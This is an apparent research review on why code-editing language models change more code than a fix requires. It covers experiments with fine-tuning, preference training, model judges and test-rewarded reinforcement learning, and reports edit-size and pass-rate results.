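Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how training on small-edit examples affects a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,141 programs in which they had planted one to ten bugs. In one version of the experiment, they trained the model to imitate the smallest fix.

In another version, which the researchers call rejection-sampled fine-tuning, the model wrote eight repairs of each program. The researchers discarded those that failed the tests, then trained the model on the three passing repairs that were closest to the smallest fix.

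They tested both models on the kinds of bugs used in training and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`. They also tested general coding ability with LiveCodeBench, where the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| What the model imitated | Familiar bugs: pass rate, excess | New bugs: pass rate, excess | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The smallest fixes | 93.2%, 0.002 | 45.8%, −0.008 | 17.7% |
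| Its own working repairs with the smallest edits | 78.2%, 0.100 | 78.0%, 0.107 | 25.7% |

Training a model to imitate the smallest fixes nearly eliminated over-editing on familiar bugs. On new bugs, its working repairs were just as small, and about a fifth of them changed fewer tokens than the known fix. But more than half of all its repairs on new bugs failed, so making small edits there didn't make it a useful editor. The model had probably learned to spot and undo particular kinds of damage rather than the broader skill of repairing code with small edits.

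Training the model on its own repairs did not cause this collapse, presumably because it could already produce those answers, but the benefit was also smaller. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with exactly one bug per program and included the untrained model, which passed 74.5% of the tests on new bugs with an excess of 0.089. After training on its own repairs, the model passed 75.8% with an excess of 0.061. The excess fell by about a third, similar to the effect of a preservation instruction across the leading models. The reduction may have been modest because even the smallest of a model's own repairs often contain unneeded changes.

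These results show that a few thousand training examples can largely determine how much code a small model changes, but they don't explain why its edits were too large to begin with.

Zhu and colleagues had eight candidate repairs for each program, so they could have run a more informative experiment by training another copy of the model on the three largest working ones. If the excess rose, that would show that large edits in the training data can cause over-editing.

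The claim about complete programs needs another test, because it attributes excessive rewriting to a lack of edits in the training data rather than to the presence of large ones. Researchers could fine-tune a model only on writing functions from scratch and check whether it then changes more code when fixing bugs. Neither experiment appears to have been run, although both would take little compute with a model of this size.

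Scores on LiveCodeBench, which measures general coding ability, fell by 15 points after training on the smallest fixes and by 7 points after training on the model's own repairs. These losses give companies a reason not to train this way. Mixing the small edits into a broader set of examples might avoid them. It would also come closer to a proper test of the data explanation, which would add small edits and change nothing else.

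### Fine-tuning on ordinary corrections

Fine-tuning can make a model's edits smaller even when the fixes in the training set aren't minimal. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three open models on 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs from TutorLLMCode, whose problems range from beginners' exercises to hard contest tasks, and then tested them on Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs. The table gives the average number of character edits between the faulty code and a working patch, with the pass rate in brackets.

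| Model | Off the shelf | After plain fine-tuning | After PAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 191 (9.7%) | 102 (10.2%) | 69 (13.0%) |
| OpenCoder-8B | 138 (7.9%) | 110 (6.8%) | 79 (10.1%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 143 (5.8%) | 94 (6.1%) | 81 (10.1%) |

Plain supervised fine-tuning shrank the edits of all three models by 20% to 47%, while the pass rate barely changed. On HumanEval-Java, a set of short buggy functions, the edits shrank by 57% to 70% and the pass rates rose.

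The answers in this training set were complete corrected programs, so training a model to print whole programs doesn't make it over-edit, provided that the answers mostly repeat code from the request. This is evidence against the simplest data explanation, that models over-edit because they are trained on complete programs. They may still over-edit because too few of those programs come with an earlier version to preserve.

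Training made the models' edits smaller, even though the training set contained larger corrections. Half of those corrections changed 11 lines or more, and the average was about 17. Before training, the models' working patches on Defects4J changed only 8 to 10 lines on average. The comparison is rough because the programs differ, but it suggests that the models learned something general about keeping existing code, rather than just copying the size of the corrections.

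Before fine-tuning, the models could already fix bugs with small edits some of the time. For DeepSeek-Coder, Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per bug and picked the working patch with the smallest edit. Before fine-tuning, these patches averaged 96 character edits, about the same as an ordinary working patch from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning apparently made such small edits the model's usual output.

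The averages cover only the bugs that each model fixed, and on Defects4J that was a small and changing set. Yang and colleagues also didn't subtract the size of the smallest fix, so some of the drop could come from fixing different bugs. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the effect was larger on HumanEval-Java, where the models fixed far more bugs.

Fine-tuning for repair does not always reduce edit size. Yang and colleagues also tested another fine-tuning method, RepairLLaMA, on DeepSeek-Coder. The fine-tuned model's working patches averaged 149 character edits, slightly more than the original model's, and only 35% of their lines also appeared in the faulty code, compared with 71% for the original model. The original model also averaged 149 when asked to fix the bug "with the minimal change". This small, older model evidently needed training to make smaller edits, which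 many larger models do when asked.

### Extra credit for copying

Yang and colleagues blame over-editing partly on how standard fine-tuning works. It tells the model what the corrected program looks like, but gives no explicit signal about which tokens to preserve and which to change. PAFT, their own method, adds one by matching the faulty program with the corrected one and giving more weight to the tokens they share. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

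$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t w_t},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the model's error in predicting token $t$, and $w_t$ is 2 for tokens of the corrected program that match the faulty one and 1 for all others. A mistake in copying thus costs twice as much as a mistake in the fix.

PAFT produced smaller edits than plain fine-tuning in every comparison, but it differs from plain fine-tuning in two other ways. PAFT also trains the model to predict the text of the request, and it presents the corrections from smallest to largest.

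Yang and colleagues tested different combinations of these changes on DeepSeek-Coder. With both other changes but no extra weight on copying, the average rose from 94 character edits to 111. Doubling the weight brought it down to 81, but quadrupling it gave 107. A version that doubled the weight without training on the request reached 112, worse than plain fine-tuning. If models over-edited mainly because training put too little weight on copying, increasing that weight should reduce the edits more consistently.

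Ordinary fine-tuning also gives a model a lot of practice at copying, since most of a corrected program usually matches the faulty one. But ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty that grows with the amount of unneeded change.

Ordering the corrections by size made the model's edits larger. This may be the most relevant finding on why models rewrite too much, because a change to the training produced the effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that ordering by size can bias a model towards more aggressive edits. The model saw the largest corrections last in each pass through the data, and recent examples may influence its edits more.

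This would be direct evidence that training a model on large edits makes it produce large edits, though it is hard to reconcile with the finding that corrections longer than the models' own patches made those patches shorter. The result comes from one small model that fixed few of the bugs, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### When copying itself goes wrong

Some of the unneeded changes that small models make are copying errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues have a large model write a short sketch of the changes and a small model output the whole file with those changes merged in. The small model doesn't have to design anything, so any other difference in the file is a mistake. In their example, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B changed the right methods but left out or damaged two others that should have stayed in the file, `tree_andmap` and `tree_ormap`.

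They then fine-tuned small models on about 118,000 examples of such merges. The share of files that exactly matched the correct result rose by an average of 41 percentage points, while CodeBLEU, a looser measure of similarity, rose by only 7. Before training, the models apparently often came close to the right file but got some detail wrong.

Suitable examples can therefore teach a model to reproduce code faithfully. But copying errors explain little of the over-editing by leading models. Adding 60 lines of input checks to fix an off-by-one bug, for example, is not a copying error.

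### Edit data judged only by pass rates

Much of the research on editing data doesn't measure edit size. The largest example, *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on roughly 127,000 artificial edits and a similar number of commits. Plain fine-tuning lowered the model's score on the Aider exercises from 59% to 49%. Keeping only the largest 5% of parameter changes and resetting the rest raised the score to 66%.

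Almost all of their results are pass rates or scores for the quality of the improved code. One benchmark's score is partly based on how closely a model's changes resemble a reference edit, but they don't report that part of the score separately. The trained model could be changing more or less code than before and still get the same scores.

Their results weaken the assumption that more edit data automatically makes a better editor. Zhu and colleagues also found that plain fine-tuning damaged abilities the model already had. Researchers comparing models trained on different amounts of edit data will therefore have to check whether smaller edits come from better judgment or from a reduced ability to make changes.

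### Output format as a rival cause

Zhu and colleagues asked every model to return its fixed function in a code block, so the models had to retype even the lines they left unchanged. *SWE-Edit* (2026) notes that most coding agents usually use find-and-replace instead, in which the model names a passage and supplies its replacement, and the software leaves everything else alone. Some of the over-editing in repair tests might therefore occur because the model has to output the whole function.

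Developers of coding tools have long compared these formats, mainly to find out which produces working edits. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (Andrejev, 2026) summarises Aider's benchmarks, which show that formats listing only the changes save tokens but lead to more edits that the software cannot apply, especially with weaker models. This comparison and the argument for whole files that Morph attributes to Cursor's developers both concern reliability, but a reliable edit can still change far more code than requested.

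The best-controlled comparison has the same limitation. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the same edits, written in different formats, and tested them on four benchmarks:

| What the model returns | Average pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| The whole program | 57.1% |
| Changed lines, located by line number | 33.2% |
| Changed lines, located by the surrounding text | 54.4% |
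| Whole functions that contain a change | 57.3% |

Cheng and colleagues argue that fragments of code are unnatural for a model that has learned from well-formed programs. This resembles the data explanation, and the good results for whole functions are consistent with it. But all the copies started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment can't show that pretraining causes the difficulty.

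They measured pass rates and output length, not the amount of unneeded change. Their most accurate diff format would also allow over-editing, because the model rewrites the whole of every function it changes.

Andrejev compared the formats in two very small models, one of which was pretrained only on Dart code and English text. Andrejev fine-tuned one version of each model to print the whole file and another to make a series of find-and-replace edits. The whole-file versions passed an automatic code check more often, at 80% versus 35% for one model and 90% versus 50% for the other.

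The whole-file answers were also somewhat closer to the reference solution, the opposite of what one would expect if printing the whole file led to needless rewriting. But closeness to the reference also depends on getting the requested change right, and the find-and-replace models often failed at that. The find-and-replace versions were also trained on about ten times as many tokens. They did best on short, local edits, the kind most repair tests use.

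There is better evidence that retyping code makes mistakes more likely. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. On tasks that needed changes in several places, the model solved 25% when the researchers blanked out exactly the regions that needed changing. It solved 8% when they made every blank one line wider, so that the model also had to reproduce some correct code. The model and the procedure were otherwise the same.

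This is a large effect for such a small change, especially since the model could see the original text while filling in the blanks. But the effect is on failures, and over-editing by definition leaves the program working. Ordinary language models may also be much better at copying than this one.

The answer format is unlikely to be the main cause of over-editing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered in the same format, but GPT-5.5's excess edits were about four times as large. Instructions to preserve existing code and the fine-tuning by Yang and colleagues both reduced edit size without changing the format. The agents that Goel and colleagues studied could change individual passages but still wrote unneeded code.

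Format may still add to the problem. Those agents changed about as much code as developers did, while GPT-5.5 changed roughly a third of each function when it repaired planted bugs. The tasks differ too much to tell how much of this contrast comes from the format. Wang-Lin and colleagues compared formats on the same programs and found that models broke correct code more often when they replaced one passage at a time, but they did not measure edit size.

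Someone could settle much of this by giving the same models the 400 repair tasks from Zhu and colleagues twice, once asking for the whole function and once for find-and-replace edits, and comparing how much each version changes beyond what the repair requires.

### From small experiments to deployed models

At least one company trains a deployed model specifically on edits. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft model that predicts a programmer's next change and returns a list of small patches, or nothing if no edit seems worthwhile. Some of its training examples come from replaying the history of earlier edits, which a collection of finished files does not contain.

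The Copilot model is an imperfect test of the data explanation because it makes suggestions while someone types rather than answering requests, and its reinforcement learning also takes into account whether an edit is necessary. Microsoft reports that an early version produced 59% fewer output tokens than the separate models it replaced. Much of that reduction probably comes from no longer retyping unchanged lines, so it is weak evidence that the model makes fewer unneeded changes. The model does show that a company can have far more edit data than its public sources suggest.

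Pretraining on whole files also doesn't easily explain why some deployed models over-edit several times as much as others, since their developers can all draw on the same public code. Whole files might give every model a tendency to rewrite, which some companies then train away and others leave alone or strengthen. In that case, the later training would determine how much over-editing users see.

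To test the effect of pretraining itself, researchers would have to train two models from scratch on the same amount of code, one on data with many commits and the other on data with none, then give both the same further training and the same repair tests. No published study appears to have done this. It would be expensive at the scale of a leading model, but models with about a billion parameters might be enough to show whether the amount of unnecessary rewriting changes.

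It would take less work to compare an open model straight after pretraining with the version its developer later released. If training on whole files causes over-editing, the pretrained version should already over-edit. If it makes small edits and the released version makes large ones, the cause lies in the later training. Cheng and colleagues came close to this comparison by testing pretrained models before and after fine-tuning on edits, but they reported only pass rates for the models before fine-tuning.

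The comparison is difficult because a model straight from pretraining often needs a few worked examples before it will carry out a request, and those examples also show it how much to change. Researchers would have to test both versions with the same examples, first using examples of small edits and then examples of large ones.

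## Preference data: whether raters and model judges reward larger changes

Preference training could cause over-editing. For example, a model might write two working answers to a request for a bug fix. One changes a single line, while the other also adds input checks and error handling. A rater might pick the longer one because it looks more thorough. Training on many such choices would make the model more likely to write edits that look thorough, even for users who wanted one changed line.

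A mild preference might be enough. For each pair of answers, DPO adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer the probability $\pi$, and before training it gave it the probability $\pi_0$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Nothing in the formula represents the size of the edit.

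Suppose a model writes the one-line fix 90% of the time and the long version 10% of the time, and raters prefer the long version 60% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the odds of the long version grow by a factor of $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 58, and the model would write the long version about 86% of the time. Real training stops well short of this limit, but even a mild preference among raters could evidently make large edits more common.

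For this to explain over-editing in the models people use, four things have to be true:

- Developers train their models on comparisons of code edits, and not only on test results.
- Those comparisons include pairs of working answers that change different amounts of code.
- Raters or model judges choose the larger change more than half the time.
- Training on their choices makes edits larger on new requests, and later training doesn't undo the effect.

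### Whether developers train on preferences about code

Preferences may matter less in coding than in other uses of language models. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) write in *Themis* that training for code generation avoids reward models, which predict how a judge would score an answer. Instead, developers run the code and reward the result. If that is right, raters have little direct influence on the most specialised part of a coding model's training.

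This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because general-purpose assistants usually also go through preference training on everyday requests. Some of those requests presumably ask for code changes, though the leading companies don't say how many.

A reward model could also favour needless changes without its developers noticing. According to Paul and colleagues, the usual datasets for testing reward models on code consist entirely of pairs in which one Python solution works and the other has a bug. A reward model can do well on these pairs regardless of how it ranks two working solutions.

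Paul and colleagues built a collection of more than 350,000 code preferences, many of them from merged GitHub commits. They presumably treat the code after the commit as better, so the changed code would always be preferred in those pairs. The pairs compare code on correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, but not on how much of the original code is kept. None of the paper's research questions concerns edit size, so it is unknown whether reward models trained on this data prefer larger edits.

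### Length bias in ordinary answers

The suspicion that raters reward larger edits comes partly from older research on prose. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the apparent improvement from preference training came from longer answers, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the benefit.

The preference for longer answers may not carry over to edits, because the length of an answer doesn't measure the size of a change. If a model returns a whole function, a one-line fix and a version with every variable renamed are about equally long, so a rater who likes long answers has no reason to prefer the renamed version. The extra length can also be in the explanation, where it doesn't affect the code. And someone who asked for an edit has the old code to compare with and has to review every change, which is work that readers of an essay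 don't have.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found that in chats about code, model judges preferred longer explanations while people preferred shorter ones. Length bias could still help explain why models add input checks, which make the answer longer, but it can hardly explain why they rename variables or reorder statements.

### What users choose

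No published study appears to have shown raters two working patches of different sizes and asked only which was better. The closest data come from EDIT-Bench, where programmers highlight code, describe a change and choose between edits by two models. Mittal and colleagues compared about 500 of these choices with those of 13 model judges.

The researchers used a language model and human annotators to list ways the two answers in a pair can differ, such as clarity or error handling. A language model then scored every pair on each criterion. The researchers used these scores to fit one statistical model to the users' choices and one to each judge's choices, to estimate how much weight users and judges put on each criterion.

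For edits, the judges gave less weight to explicit, clear code than users did. Mittal and colleagues suggest that judges mainly check whether a model made the requested change "correctly and minimally", while users treat an edit as a chance to improve the code. That would support the idea that raters reward larger changes, at least for human raters. But they also write in their introduction that developers expect edits to be precise, which would count against it. Neither remark is based on a measurement of how much code the chosen edits changed, and a user can prefer clearer code without wanting more of it rewritten.

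In one example, the user chose the edit with less error handling and more comments, while the model judge chose the more robust one. This goes against the idea that people reward thoroughness, and suggests that a model judge may favor defensive code more than the user does, though a single case can't establish a pattern.

The data could probably show whether users prefer larger changes. The two edits differed by 9 lines in the median pair and by at least 68 lines in one pair out of 20. Someone could discard the pairs in which either edit fails, measure how much of the original each remaining edit changes, and count how often users chose the larger change. If most pairs remained, 500 pairs would be enough to detect a preference of about 56% or more.

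Other records of users' choices are less relevant. *Copilot Arena* (2025) breaks down programmers' preferences by task type, context length and programming language, but not by edit size. *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?* (2024) reports that in one task, the code suggestions participants accepted were longer than those they rejected. These were completions, which add code and don't have to replace any. Accepting a longer one saves typing, and the average suggestion was at most about two lines long.

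### What model judges reward

Developers can replace human raters with a language model, which is much cheaper. There is some evidence that model judges give higher ratings to code with superfluous parts. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked six models whether contest programs were correct, before and after changes that did not affect what the programs did. One change added a function that the program never calls.

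A single unused function had no consistent effect. On Python programs, GPT-4o accepted fewer of the correct ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted slightly more. When Moon and colleagues added more such functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient:

| Unused functions added | Correct programs the judge accepted | Wrong programs the judge accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 37% |
| 1 | 82% | 43% |
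| 2 | 83% | 40% |
| 4 | 85% | 50% |
| 6 | 88% | 55% |
| 8 | 89% | 53% |

Adding eight unused functions made the correct programs about six times as long, far more than even heavy over-editing adds to a function. The judge also received no earlier version of the code, so it couldn't detect any change. The experiment shows that useless code can win approval from a model judge, but not that a judge would choose the larger of two working patches.

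Moon and colleagues also replaced variable names with 24 random letters. This made the verdicts more favourable in 80% of the comparisons, although a human reader would find such code very hard to follow. A judge like this would probably not penalise a patch for unrequested variable renaming.

All six judges date from 2025 or earlier, but a newer study describes a similar weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges give too much weight to conventional names, tidy structure and descriptive comments, and too little to faults that only appear when the code runs. One judge gave some code 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. GPT-5.5 also added defensive code in most of its large rewrites.

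Apart from any preference for length, model judges might reward rewriting because they underrate code written by people. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that they systematically underestimate the correctness of such code, perhaps because it looks less natural to them than code written by language models. A judge with this bias could rate a patch that replaces a programmer's lines with model-written ones as more correct than a patch that leaves them alone. Nobody seems to have tested this on edits.

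On actual edits, the judges agreed with users about as often as they would by chance. When Mittal and colleagues counted only the pairs in which a judge's choice didn't depend on the order of the answers, GPT-5 agreed with the user 53% of the time, and the best judge 56%. The two reward models agreed with users in 46% and 47% of pairs. Model judges' preferences can therefore differ a lot from users' own, but these results don't show whether the judges favour larger edits, smaller ones or neither.

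A model judge's instructions probably affect its judgments as much as its default preferences do. *BigCodeArena* (2025) tells its model judge to look for an answer that implements the requested features "without adding or omitting functionality", which should count against unrequested additions. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a repair system with a model judge that predicts whether engineers would accept a patch. The designers included the judge partly because a working patch can contain stylistic changes that engineers don't like.

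A larger patch can also deserve a higher rating. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a judge that scores patches against a list of requirements. The judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the tests, some of them because they fixed only part of the problem. A larger patch would sometimes be better in such cases. A fair test of whether raters reward size itself therefore needs bugs that a small fix repairs completely.

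### Developers who compared patches

Two studies of human judgment appear to contradict the explanation that raters reward larger changes. In Zhu and colleagues' study, three developers compared 100 pairs of patches, and when a majority had a preference, it was nearly always for the smaller edit. All three gave the same answer about ease of review on 77 of the pairs.

Zhu and colleagues asked only about ease of review and faithfulness to the original. Faithfulness is nearly the same thing that excess edit distance measures. Ease of review is closer to what a programmer cares about, but someone can find a short patch easier to review and still think the longer one is better work.

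Yang and colleagues gave three annotators with doctorates in computer science 50 real Java bugs, each with two patches that passed the tests. For each bug, the annotators had to pick the more reasonable patch, with no ties allowed. They were instructed to prefer the patch that best preserved the original intent while "avoiding unnecessary modifications", so a preference for smaller changes was part of the task.

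The two studies show that developers can recognise unnecessary changes and largely agree on them, but neither measures which patch people would choose without guidance. If a company asked its raters to consider ease of review, they would probably prefer small edits, and training on those preferences would then reduce over-editing.

The annotators' choices also suggest that a better test would count edited characters, not just changed lines. On randomly chosen pairs, the number of edited characters predicted their choices well, with agreement beyond chance of 0.65 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The number of changed lines did much worse, at 0.36 to 0.51, so a study that counted only lines could miss a real preference about edit size.

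### Preference training that shrinks edits

Preference pairs can change how much a model edits. Zhu and colleagues sampled repairs from Qwen3-4B, as in their fine-tuning experiment, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the smallest working edit to the largest. Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 repairs per program and ranked them by a score that combines whether the repair passes the tests with how precisely it fixes the bugs. They then paired the best two with the worst two.

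| Model | Edit size before and after DPO | Pass rate before and after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, one bug per program (Zhu and colleagues) | excess of 0.089, then 0.013 | 74.5%, then 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Zhan and colleagues) | 15.3 lines, then 8.7 | 36.5%, then 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Zhan and colleagues) | 13.7 lines, then 7.3 | 41.2%, then 56.6% |

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues is cleaner for this purpose because both answers in every pair worked and they differed systematically in edit size. DPO, which trained the model to prefer the small edits over the large ones, removed about 85% of the excess. Training the model to imitate its own smallest repairs had removed only about a third.

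The pass rate probably dropped because both answers in every pair passed, so the pairs contained no information about correctness, and a model can always make an edit smaller by doing too little. Zhan and colleagues included passing in their ranking, and their pass rates rose by about 15 points. Their models and tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The drop also didn't occur in every version of the experiment. When Zhu and colleagues trained on programs with one to ten bugs, the DPO model repaired 78.7% of programs with new kinds of bugs, about as many as the model trained to imitate small repairs. Its excess was 0.092 on those bugs, compared with 0.021 on familiar ones, which means that much of its tendency to make small repairs didn't transfer. Its score on LiveCodeBench, which measures general coding ability, also fell by 4.6 points.

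The cause of the reduced edits in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues is less clear. Many of their pairs must have contained a working answer and a failing one, so the model may have learned to avoid large rewrites partly because they failed. Edit precision rose only from 36% to 41% for the smaller model and from 44% to 52% for the larger one. The no-edit rate stayed at 31% for the smaller model and rose from 37% to 41% for the larger one. All the pairs came from broken programs, which may be why the training did little to teach the models to leave correct code alone.

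AdaPatcher, an older repair system, first locates the bug and then fixes it with a model trained using a variant of DPO that favours small changes. In tests by Yang and colleagues, AdaPatcher's working patches averaged 112 character edits, compared with 143 for DeepSeek-Coder's, and both systems had a pass rate of about 6%. The bug locator may account for some of the difference in patch size. Zhan and colleagues also tried DPO on a model that trims finished patches, following Luo and colleagues, and it did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

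In all of these experiments, the researchers chose pairs that favoured small edits. The results make it plausible that pairs favouring large edits would make a model over-edit, since DPO works the same way whichever kind of edit is preferred. But they are no evidence that the raters or judges at any company preferred large edits. Zhu and colleagues could test the reverse effect with their existing data by swapping the chosen and rejected answers and training another copy of the model.

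### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would use pairs of working patches for the same planted bug, one close to the smallest fix and one much larger. The passing repairs that Zhu and colleagues collected should supply plenty of pairs. Raters would see the user's request, the old code and both patches, each with the same short explanation, and would answer only "Which answer is better?" A separate group would say which patch in each pair is easier to review, to show how much the choice depends on the question asked.

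The study would have to be larger than the existing ones. It would need about 200 pairs to detect a 60% preference for the larger patch, and about 800 to detect a 55% preference. Showing some raters the complete function and others only the changed lines would also help. Raters who see only the finished function may notice the extra checks but not the rewritten code, which may make them more likely to reward the larger patch.

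Researchers could run model judges and public reward models on the same pairs at little cost, then train three copies of a small model with DPO, one on the raters' real choices, one on those choices reversed, and one on random choices. If raters tended to choose the larger patch, and only the copy trained on their real choices began to make larger edits, that would be strong evidence for the rater explanation.

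Even that would show only what preference training can do, which may differ from what it did to a released model. Without training anything, a company could learn a good deal about its own models by looking at the pairs of code edits in its preference data where both pass the tests, and counting how often the larger edit was preferred.

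## Reinforcement learning experiments with test-passing rewards

Reinforcement learning from tests involves no raters, so rater preferences can't make the edits larger. If this training causes over-editing, it must be through which answers pass the tests. People claim either that a test-only reward does nothing to keep edits small or, more strongly, that it makes them larger than they were before. Only the stronger claim would make this training a cause of over-editing.

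### How a test-only reward acts on edit size

GRPO has the model write several answers to the same task and compares their rewards. If answer $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover all the answers to that task. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

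Suppose a model writes four repairs of an off-by-one bug. Two pass the tests, one by changing 1 line and the other by changing 60, and the other two fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing repair a score of +1 and each failing repair a score of −1, so training encourages the 60-line repair as much as the one-line repair.

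Whether edits grow also depends on the failures. A rough guide is the sum of each answer's score multiplied by the number of lines it changes. If each failing repair changed 2 lines, the sum is 1 + 60 − 2 − 2 = 57, and training favours larger edits. If each changed 50 lines, the sum is −39, and training favours smaller ones. The reward itself favours larger edits only if they pass more often.

Zhan and colleagues had their starting models, Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, write 16 repairs of each training program. Smaller edits passed slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.13 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger. A test-only reward should therefore have made edits slightly smaller at the start of training, if it affected their size at all. The correlation could change as the models learn, but Zhan and colleagues report it only for the starting models.

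On many tasks the reward gives no signal, because every score is zero when all the answers pass or all fail. In one training run by Zhan and colleagues, all six answers passed in 51% of the groups and all six failed in 14%, so with a test-only reward the model would have learned nothing from about two-thirds of the groups. On programs the model can already repair, edit size can therefore change as a side effect of what the model learns from other tasks.

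GRPO may also have a bias towards length. Its original form averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on the quality of generated code, says this bias plausibly contributes to verbose code but notes that nobody had directly tested its effect on code quality.

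Experiments by Zhan and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning need not mean larger edits. Training with a reward based only on passing tests lengthened the 9-billion-parameter model's reasoning from about 2,500 tokens to the limit of 4,096. Training with a reward that also depended on the edit lengthened the reasoning just as much, but the model's edits shrank from 13.7 lines to 3.0.

### Edit size while training proceeds

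Two groups tracked edit size during training that rewarded only passing tests, and both saw it grow. Ke and colleagues trained models on Python and on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They measured edit size as the number of changed lines divided by the number of lines in the broken program. As training went on, the models repaired more programs, but this ratio also rose and eventually passed 0.6, or more than 60 changed lines in a 100-line program.

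Zhan and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 5,274 broken Python programs from the *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. The average edit grew from 3.94 lines to 8.28, despite a prompt instruction to make minimal edits. Edit size rose and fell with the pass rate for the first 150 steps, then kept growing in bursts after the pass rate began to level off.

Most of the extra four lines must have been unnecessary. A model that repairs more bugs has to change more lines, but these programs contain at most four one-line bugs. On separate test programs, the share of bugs the model repaired rose by about 12 percentage points, which accounts for at most half a line per program.

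Zhan and colleagues also trained the model with their own reward, which gives two-thirds of the weight to passing the tests and one-third to a score for repairing the bugs precisely. This model reached the same pass rate with much smaller edits, so the larger edits weren't needed to pass more tests.

### Edit size after training

The growth is much harder to see on the 1,205 programs that Zhan and colleagues kept out of training. The table compares each model before and after training with the test-only reward. The no-edit rate comes from a separate set of 1,512 correct programs.

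| Model | Pass rate | Bugs repaired | Edited lines per task | Edit precision | No-edit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.5%, then 55.1% | 48.5%, then 60.1% | 15.3, then 13.8 | 35.8%, then 30.0% | 30.6%, then 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.2%, then 63.9% | 53.1%, then 68.4% | 13.7, then 11.9 | 43.9%, then 41.7% | 36.6%, then 30.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.9%, then 76.3% | 74.1%, then 71.0% | 7.4, then 7.9 | 49.8%, then 43.2% | 31.1%, then 26.9% |

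After training, the two smaller models changed fewer lines, and the largest changed half a line more. Edit precision and the no-edit rate fell in all three models.

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's average edit was about four times as large on these programs (15.3 lines) as on the training programs (3.94 lines). Zhan and colleagues don't explain the gap. The held-out programs are harder because the benchmark's filter removes programs that most leading models repaired perfectly, while the training set includes such programs. The researchers also sampled answers more randomly in training. Neither difference seems large enough to produce a fourfold gap, so the two averages may not count the same answers. The rise from 3.94 to 8.28 lines is therefore best read as a trend within one run.

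After training, the two smaller models changed fewer lines on average, but their edits became less precise. Both can happen because the average includes failed attempts, and a few enormous rewrites can dominate it. The starting models probably produced more of these rewrites than the trained ones. Edit precision gives every task equal weight and counts a complete failure as zero, so it should rise when a model repairs more bugs, but it still fell in these two models.

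Dividing precision by the share of bugs repaired gives a crude correction. This ratio falls from 0.74 to 0.50 for the smallest model, from 0.83 to 0.61 for the middle one and from 0.67 to 0.61 for the largest. When the models repaired a bug, they apparently changed more unneeded lines than before. Unlike the average edit size, this supports the strong claim.

The effect is largest but least certain for the smallest model. In a separate comparison of reward weights, Zhan and colleagues report a precision of 33.4% for that model with a test-only reward, only 2.4 points below the starting model. In the main test-only run, the model also lost 21 points on CruxEval, which tests whether models can work out the inputs or outputs of short functions, while the 9-billion-parameter model had no such loss. The smallest model's larger edits in that run may therefore be partly a result of more general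 damage from training.

Results on harder programs are also mixed. On bugs that span several lines or come from real repositories, test-only training lowered precision by 2.7 points in the smallest model and 9.0 in the largest, and didn't change it in the middle one. But on SWE-bench Verified, the largest model's successful patches changed 62% more lines than the developers' before training and 47% more after. The model solved about the same share of issues before and after (67.9% and 69.5%), so a very different set of tasks can't explain the improvement.

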